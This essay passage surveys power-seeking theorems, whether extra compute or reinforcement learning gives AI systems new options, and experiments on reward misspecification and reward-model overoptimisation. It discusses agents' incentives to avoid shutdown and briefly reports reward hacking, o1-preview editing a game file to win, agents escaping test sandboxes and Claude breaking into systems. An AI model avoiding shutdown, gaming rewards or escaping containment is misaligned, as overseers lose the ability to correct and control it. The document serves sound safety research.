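Omohundro argued that a chess robot would have a reason to guard its off switch. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking how many goals would give an agent such a reason.

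Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten outcomes and stay there, and one of them is being shut down. The agent cares only about where it ends up. If its order of preference is random, each outcome is equally likely to come first, so shutdown comes first in one out of ten orderings, and the agent does best by staying on in the other nine. With 18 other outcomes instead of nine, it does best by staying on in 18 out of 19 orderings.

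The theorems take any reward function and consider every version of it made by swapping which states earn which rewards, so they do not need a random draw. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign those values. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four.

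The original theorem shows only that at least half of the versions favour the larger set of outcomes or are indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli show that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of the versions favour the larger set or are indifferent, which gives the figures of nine in ten and 18 in 19.

The same count applies to outcomes other than shutdown. For example, under nine orderings in ten, a robot would also prefer to end up somewhere other than the north-east corner of the room. But it can pass through the corner on its way to something else, whereas it can't leave the state of being switched off, so an agent that wants any other outcome must avoid shutdown altogether.

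Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent can expect 1/2 with one outcome available, 2/3 with a choice of two, and 3/4 with a choice of three. More options mean more power in this sense, but seeking power is not always best. In one of their small environments, the first action leads to a choice of three outcomes and the second to a choice of only two of those three. The first action gives more power, but it is a detour for most goals and is the best action for only a third of them.

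Like the bit measure, the count depends on what one treats as an outcome. If there were ten ways to shut the agent down, the agent cared which was used, and there were nine other outcomes, some form of shutdown would come first in ten out of every 19 orderings. For AlphaZero, whose states are chess positions, the theorems would favour moves that keep the game open over moves that end it at once. They imply nothing about its off switch, which is not among those states.

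### Agents that do not optimise

The first theorems are about optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli reply that optimality is not needed. The same fractions hold for an agent that accepts any outcome it values above some threshold, one that picks the best of a few randomly drawn outcomes, and one that usually picks the outcome it values most. They even hold for an agent that seeks the outcome it values least.

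For all of these agents, changing the numbers that define the goal can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents *retargetable*. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its goal, because that agent isn't retargetable.

An agent must also be competent enough to reach the outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewarding it for objects in other rooms can't redirect it to them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be redirected. The paper speculates that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable.

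When the result is extended this widely, the same counting argument supports opposite predictions, depending on whether the agent cares about consequences. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals are defined over final outcomes, most of them favour climbing down, because survival leads to many outcomes. If goals are defined over the actions themselves, four out of five favour doing something else, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli list agents that are retargetable only over actions among the less worrying cases.

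Training also may not give an agent the goal of maximising its reward, and Turner himself has argued that reward shapes a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this as a caution against extending results about optimal policies to trained ones. It also discusses a later theorem that replaces optimality with the assumption that a trained agent has acquired some goal consistent with its training. This assumption is more realistic, but only evidence about actual agents can support it.

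### Which preferences are likely

Counting treats every version of a reward function alike, but designers do not choose at random. If a company tests its robots and sells only those that accept being switched off, knowing that nine in ten orderings favour staying on does not help predict how the robots it sells will behave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorems.

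In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the power-seeking theorems fail to establish the third claim, which is the one arguments about catastrophe depend on.

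The bank example works because Thorstad has several goals that limit one another. A reward function in the theorems can include such limits, for example by giving a very low value to any state reached by robbery. But the count gives no extra weight to functions of this kind, however hard people work to instil them.

Thorstad also thinks that systems trained on human writing are less likely to have crude goals. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands the objection, but a reply in conversation is a poor guide to what an agent does with tools. For example, o1-preview edited the game file to win, even though it could presumably have explained why that is cheating.

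*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea. It uses random preferences to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no set of preferences. It also drops the assumption, common to the earlier theorems, that the agent adds up rewards over time. It still finds that power is useful for most goals. For many pairs of options, however, we cannot tell which gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants, and the result predicts nothing about those pairs. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can have its favourite. A route planner or a chess program has no such chance, so the result is least informative about the systems people usually call narrow.

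### From possible harm to likely harm

None of these theorems gives the probability that a particular system will find a harmful option, or that it will take one it has found. Suppose a system can choose from a million policies, and the one with the highest proxy score is harmful. A search that tries a thousand policies at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A search that moves step by step towards higher scores might find it almost at once or never, depending on how the neighbouring policies score. The proxy is equally hackable whichever search is used. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight hackability by how likely a system is to encounter the relevant policies during optimisation. That would require knowing something about the search as well as the set of policies.

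Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw the much stronger conclusion that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. They argue that the objectives of general-purpose AI are bound to be imperfect, that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make the imperfection disastrous, and that capable systems will tend to resist correction.

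The theorems support the first step fairly well. They do not show that a disastrous point exists for a given system, or that the danger always grows with optimisation. A limit on optimisation may still be a sensible precaution when the possible loss is large and irreversible, but where it is set matters. In the three-policy example, stopping the search at the mixture gives a true value of 1.9, while letting it continue to A gives 3.

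## What extra compute adds: better choices among the same options, or new ones

Theorems about larger sets of options don't establish whether more compute gives a system a larger set. A chess program has the same legal moves on a faster computer, but a language model that makes ten thousand attempts instead of ten may write something nobody would have seen in only ten.

### AlphaZero's tree search

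AlphaZero chooses a move by growing a tree. The current position is the root, each branch is a legal move, and each move leads to a position with branches of its own. Silver and colleagues describe a search made up of many simulations, which go roughly like this:

1. Start from the current position. Pick a legal move to which the network gives a high probability, which has led to good positions in earlier simulations, and which few simulations have tried.
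2. Do the same in the next position, playing for both sides, until the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree.
3. Have the network estimate the result of the game from there.
4. Include that estimate in the average value of every move along the path, and add one to each move's count of visits.

At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits, or picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

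Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Early simulations mostly try the first. If it leads to mediocre positions and the second leads to good ones, later simulations try the second more often, and the program ends up playing it even though the network ranked it lower. Some simulations still try the third move, because the rule for picking moves favours those with few visits.

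AlphaZero's search can add only legal moves as branches, because the rules of chess determine which branches exist. With a minute per move instead of 40 milliseconds, AlphaZero examines about 4.8 million positions instead of 3,200, but it still chooses among the same moves. Its choices get better on average, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

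A longer search models more of the game. It may find a sacrifice that a short search would have missed because the benefit comes twelve moves later. In that sense the program has a new plan, though the plan consists entirely of legal moves.

### Exchanging training for search

AlphaZero's training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the visit counts from its searches, and its estimates closer to the results of the practice games. The network gradually learns to predict, without searching, what a search would have found, so more training can replace some of the searching when the system is used.

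Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute can replace compute at use in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and had saved versions of them play some 700 million games against one another. On the largest board, ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less compute at use. For example, an agent with ten times the training could examine 20 positions per move and play as well as one that examined 300. Extra training can replace no more search once the agent examines only one position per move.

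While compute was still improving play, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones notes that a trivial game would give the same result if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Jones accepts that the resemblance may be a coincidence, but the game is a good illustration of how compute can improve a choice without adding options, since both players draw from the same range of numbers.

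Hex also limits what extra compute can add, because no agent can improve on perfect play. The best agents scored evenly against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar steady gains from compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Chess without a queen

Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess, but removing some of the stronger side's pieces lowers what it can achieve. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used such a handicap to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. The post put AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 per cent. It used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. By this reckoning,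 AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should "reliably crush" it.

Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method, have since trained networks specially for games that Leela starts with pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) valued a point of material at roughly 70 Elo instead of 200. At that rate, playing without a queen, which is worth nine points, would be a handicap of about 630 Elo, whereas the forum post had assumed 2,000. The results below come from *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025).

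| Piece missing | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14 to 2 to the chess engine Leela when it started without a knight. Kaufman recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook. But he drew a match against Leela without its queen, at an even faster speed.

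*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes games in which the chess engine Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move, before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14.

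When it started without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in blitz but only about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman, who now works on these networks, expects its results to get worse with every minute added. The original claim may still hold for slow games, and for AlphaZero itself, which never trained for such handicaps. But it looks wrong as a general statement, because a player needs nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against Leela when it starts without its queen.

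Leela's permitted moves have not changed. According to Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about computer chess, playing the best moves matters much less in these games than creating and maintaining tension. Often the engine has to worsen its position to get a chance of winning. A perfect opponent with an extra queen would still win every time, so the game does limit what Leela can achieve. But human opponents make mistakes, and people had underestimated how much a program could gain from those mistakes using only legal moves. In Jerusalem, everyone who won a game with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess.

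### When a model has to produce its own options

A chess program gets its list of moves from the rules. A language model has to write its own candidates, and chance partly determines which ones it writes. If an option has probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the probability of getting it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An option that a model produces once in 10,000 tries has a 1 per cent chance of turning up in 100 tries and a 63 per cent chance in 10,000. More tries can't produce an option with probability zero, but few texts have a probability of exactly zero. Even picking words at random would produce the solution to a hard problem, given an astronomical number of tries. The practical question is whether an option is likely to turn up in the number of tries somebody can run.

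Not seeing an option in a small sample is weak evidence that it is out of reach. In Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, Claude broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including such a break-in. This calculation fails if the runs affect one another, as when agents leave messages that later agents find.

#### Best-of-n sampling

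Producing many candidates is useful only if something picks out the good ones. In best-of-n sampling, a scorer picks the best of a model's n attempts, which changes the outputs users see without changing the model.

The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we divide each output's probability under the new system by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm, and average the results over the new system's outputs.

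For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Suppose that no two outputs get the same score, and let u be the probability that the original model writes something with a lower score than a given output. The worst output has a u of about 0 and the best a u of about 1. A candidate wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n candidates could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore makes an output n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of that factor is

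ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If outputs can tie or repeat, the divergence may be smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. For n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, which is 1.84 nats after rounding, or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

These bits differ from Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation power, which measure how highly a single result ranks. On average, one in 17 of the original model's outputs would score at least as well as the best of 16, which is about 4 bits on his measure.

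The factor n × u^(n−1) is never greater than n, so best-of-16 can make an output at most 16 times as likely. A probability of one in 10,000 rises to at most 16 in 10,000, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

The result can be harmful even when the divergence is small. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful plan once in 10,000 tries, and the scorer ranks that plan above everything else. Best-of-10,000 will output the plan 63 per cent of the time, although the bound on the divergence is only 8.2 nats. Scorers that are trained models can have such flaws, and drawing more samples makes the search more likely to find them.

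### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model. In a common version, a language model attempts mathematical or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

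Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved at least once in a given number of tries. They tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva set of mathematical problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, success at one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while success at 256 tries fell.

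Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of its tries. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of its tries and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But with 64 tries at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

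The original models might have been getting answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning. The original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its tries. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, known as distillation, raised its success at every number of tries tested.

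Liu and colleagues (2025) came to a more hopeful conclusion with ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for many more steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the longer training let models solve more problems, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall.

#### The replies of 2026

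*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, they all get the same reward, so the comparison gives no basis for favouring any of them, and the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve.

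To fix this, they show the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then continue with reinforcement learning. They do this three times, with new problems each time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, averaged over two years of the AIME (an American mathematics competition) and a broader set of 500 problems.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With a teacher's solutions |
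|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Ordinary training lowered the average by only 0.5 points, but Qwen3-8B gained 14 points and Llama lost 15. Adding a teacher raised the average by 9.8 points and helped all five models. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since the teacher supplies solutions that the model was not finding by itself.

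Qwen3-8B's gain from ordinary training is harder to reconcile with their view. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish and format an answer, because the untrained model solved none of the AIME problems on its first try.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that can search a small collection of texts. Some questions need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. With 64 tries and up to five searches in each, the agent solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after. With one try, its success rate fell from 36.3 per cent before training to 33.5 per cent after. Its score in mathematics, which was not part of the training, stayed at 84 out of 100.

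The paper describes this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. If each of those six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22 per cent of the time. The paper's own analysis also suggests that training mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had. Training by imitation, using expert solutions to the same 200 problems, lowered the score to 73, so learning from examples does not always widen what a model can do.

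Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70 per cent, it completes the task about 16.8 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

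To test this idea, researchers trained models on single steps in four unfamiliar systems of algebra, then gave them problems of two to five steps. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

The untrained model can do the task, but very unreliably. By Wang and colleagues' own formula, it would succeed at least once in 128 tries 27 per cent of the time, and at least once in 1,000 tries 91 per cent of the time. They treat the task as impossible for the model on the grounds that 128 tries would produce no success.

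Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar reuse of skills in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of steps that had not appeared in training. They remained weak at some arrangements, even when the number of steps was the same.

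It is still disputed whether reinforcement learning gives a model new options or only improves its choices among existing ones. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on one engineer's training runs, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that the effect depends on the task: reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already gives the desired outputs a reasonable probability.

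Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" ability. If an ability is new only when its probability was exactly zero before training, then even AlphaZero's training gave it no new abilities. A program that picks legal moves at random could play any game that the trained AlphaZero plays, although with 30 legal moves at each turn, it would match 40 moves in a row only about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. Yet hardly anyone would say that AlphaZero could already play chess before its training.

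A more useful question for assessing harm is whether an option is likely to appear in the number of tries a system will get. Reinforcement learning adds options in this sense when it makes a very rare output common enough to appear, and removes them when it makes an output rarer. Yue and colleagues may be right that the original model could already produce the solutions, but if one of them is a way to break into a computer, making it more likely to appear still increases the risk.

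### A search that widens as it improves

A search may also find better ways of searching. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates this on a grid where each point stands for an algorithm and has a value for how well that algorithm searches. The system starts at a random point. In each round, its resources grow by 0.1 per cent and it moves to a better neighbouring point if there is one. It then checks every point in a box around it and jumps to the best. The system's intelligence is the value of its current point multiplied by its resources. The box grows with intelligence, so a stronger system can find a distant peak that a weaker one would miss.

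niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, the largest with about 43 million points. In nine runs, intelligence jumped suddenly at some point after the first round, and one jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. In another run, the value of the system's point rose from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246 within a few rounds. It then stuck at 246, with only the slow growth in resources adding to the system's intelligence.

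The jumps follow fairly directly from putting a growing box on a landscape with many peaks, so they are not surprising. niplav lists several reasons to distrust the model. Real algorithms don't lie on a grid, and an endlessly branching tree would represent them better. The values come from a method for drawing artificial mountains, which makes most points fairly good, whereas most real algorithms would be useless. The search also keeps rechecking the same points, and one of the 14 runs is probably invalid. niplav later commented that they no longer really endorsed the post and had hoped people would forget it.

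The model still illustrates how the options a system models can grow while the options it is permitted stay fixed. Every point was on the grid from the start, but a weak system could compare only the nearest ones. AlphaZero's training has a similar loop, in which a better network improves the search and a better search improves the network, but the training always stays within the rules of chess.

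### How compute can add options

Longer plans are the simplest example of new options. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 100 plans of two steps and ten billion plans of ten steps. More compute can let the agent take the extra steps if the interface allows them. An agent that may search only once can't look up a film's director and then the director's nationality, however often it tries, unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer. But longer plans don't help with every task. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, allowing agents more than two searches helped little, both before and after reinforcement learning.

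Extra compute can also improve a system's model of the world. A route planner that simulated a thousand drivers could compare the traffic jams its advice would cause. Its permitted options would still be routes, and its effective options would also stay the same, since ordinary route planners already cause traffic jams. But it could now choose a route because of the jam that would result. Whether that is good or bad depends on the objective. A planner that scores routes by the whole town's travel time would avoid jams, while one that scores them by a single customer's travel time might create a jam to keep other drivers out of the way.

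People usually decide which tools an agent gets, such as a browser or a command line. Extra compute does not by itself give an agent internet access. But an agent that already has some tools may use extra compute to get more, as OpenAI's agents did when they found software flaws that let them out of their isolated test environment. Those routes were among the agents' effective options from the start, although OpenAI did not know about them.

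Writing programs goes further, because a program can do things its author could not do directly. A language model would be slow and unreliable at listing all 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock, but it can write a few lines of code that try every one. It can also write a program that runs a separate search, with its own objective and compute. For example, a model that plays chess badly could write a chess engine and let the engine choose the moves.

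This route requires a suitable interface and suitable training. Even with a command line, a network trained only on chess would have almost no chance of writing a useful program. Someone typing at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would produce a particular 20-character command about once in 4 × 10³⁹ attempts. Running the network with a thousand times more compute would make no practical difference to those odds, whereas training it on text about computers could improve them enormously.

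## Experiments on capability and the exploitation of flawed objectives

If more capable agents are better at exploiting a flawed objective, then making an agent more capable without changing its objective should raise its proxy score and, at some point, lower its true score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by giving reinforcement learning agents deliberately flawed rewards. They separately varied the size of the agent's network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

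### Nine flawed rewards

The agents worked in four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars, while the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the rules on social distancing. In the third, the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies.

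The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a known flaw, and trained networks of different sizes on them. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
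| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | No weight on political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

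The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour usually changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

### The car that never merges

The clearest phase transition happened where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all the cars. The agent controls some of the cars that need to merge.

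Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and two are on the slip road. If the two merge, everyone has to slow down to 85 km/h, which is then the average speed. If they stop on the slip road instead, 20 cars travel at 100 km/h and two at zero, for an average of 91 km/h. The proxy prefers this. But over a journey of five kilometres, merging gives everyone a trip of 3.5 minutes, whereas if the stopped cars end up taking 15 minutes, the average trip is 4.1 minutes. (These figures are only an illustration.)

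In the experiment, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars before the merge. Pan and colleagues mark this transition on a chart without giving a parameter count, but it evidently happened in networks that are small by today's standards. Their example of a trustworthy policy for this case had one hidden layer of four units. Of the 23 policies they labelled, they judged seven problematic.

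### More options or more capability?

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", and take it to depend on all four factors they varied. This definition combines the options an agent has with its ability to find good ones, but the experiments partly separate the two.

A larger network can represent more policies, but it does not add any permitted actions, since every car could brake to a standstill from the start. "Always brake" is about as simple as a policy can be, and a network with four hidden units could presumably represent it. The result at the slip road therefore probably comes from capability, with the larger networks being better at finding a policy that was also available to the small ones.

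Longer training does not change the options available to the system either. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, more training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but further training raised the proxy while the true reward fell. The same flaw had caused no harm when the network was made larger, so a proxy that works when capability increases in one way can fail when it increases in another.

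Only the test of action precision adds permitted options. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration in the traffic simulation to the nearest multiple of some step, then made the step smaller. The true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same, so the agents seem to have ended up with different policies that scored about equally on the proxy. They were not trading true reward for a higher proxy score, which is what people usually mean by reward hacking.

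Better observations gave a similar result. When the simulated city tested more people for infection, the agent had the same three actions but could tell more situations apart. Its proxy reward showed no clear change, and its true reward tended to fall slightly.

The outcome people worry about, a rising proxy and a falling true reward, therefore appeared with larger networks and longer training. This experiment gives little evidence that extra actions alone produce it.

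### What counted as failure

Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger networks in the epidemic simulation tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. Many patients would be happy with the larger insulin networks, which reduced the patient's risk but spent more on insulin, at $0.32 a unit, than they saved in emergency visits, at $1,350 each.

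Capability sometimes helped. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, lived longer and usually scored more points, which was the true objective. (A few agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

Most of the proxies, including some that led to reward hacking, had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Only average speed at the merge, the proxy in the paper's most vivid example, had a negative correlation.

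The abrupt changes are harder to dismiss, because tests on small networks alone would have given little warning of what larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

### Optimising against a model of human preferences

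Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand. Developers of language models often instead use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

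Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised model. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is the gain in gold score. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws undo the benefit. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β.

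For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples. The whole gain would be lost at a divergence of 25 nats, but reaching that would take some 200 billion samples, so nobody using best-of-n with these constants would get that far.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The researchers attribute most of the decline to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

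Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

In a comparison of only two sizes, the more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. The models, with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

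### How the curves have held up

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a later result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, including best-of-n. How soon the decline begins depends on how good the proxy is.

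Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Raising the divergence K stops helping once K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and raising it further risks over-optimisation. Log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Ignoring constants, 500 times as much data therefore supports only about twice the divergence and a gain about 40 per cent larger.

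Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak score. A rule using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that data helps slowly than that it helps at this exact rate. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or with models trained by reinforcement learning.

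The finding about model size looks less secure. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest writer, with eight billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The four-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger writers did better and improved almost to the end.

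This does not strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured divergence instead of training steps, because a large model may change more per step. But it means a training schedule that is safe for a small model may be too long for a large one.

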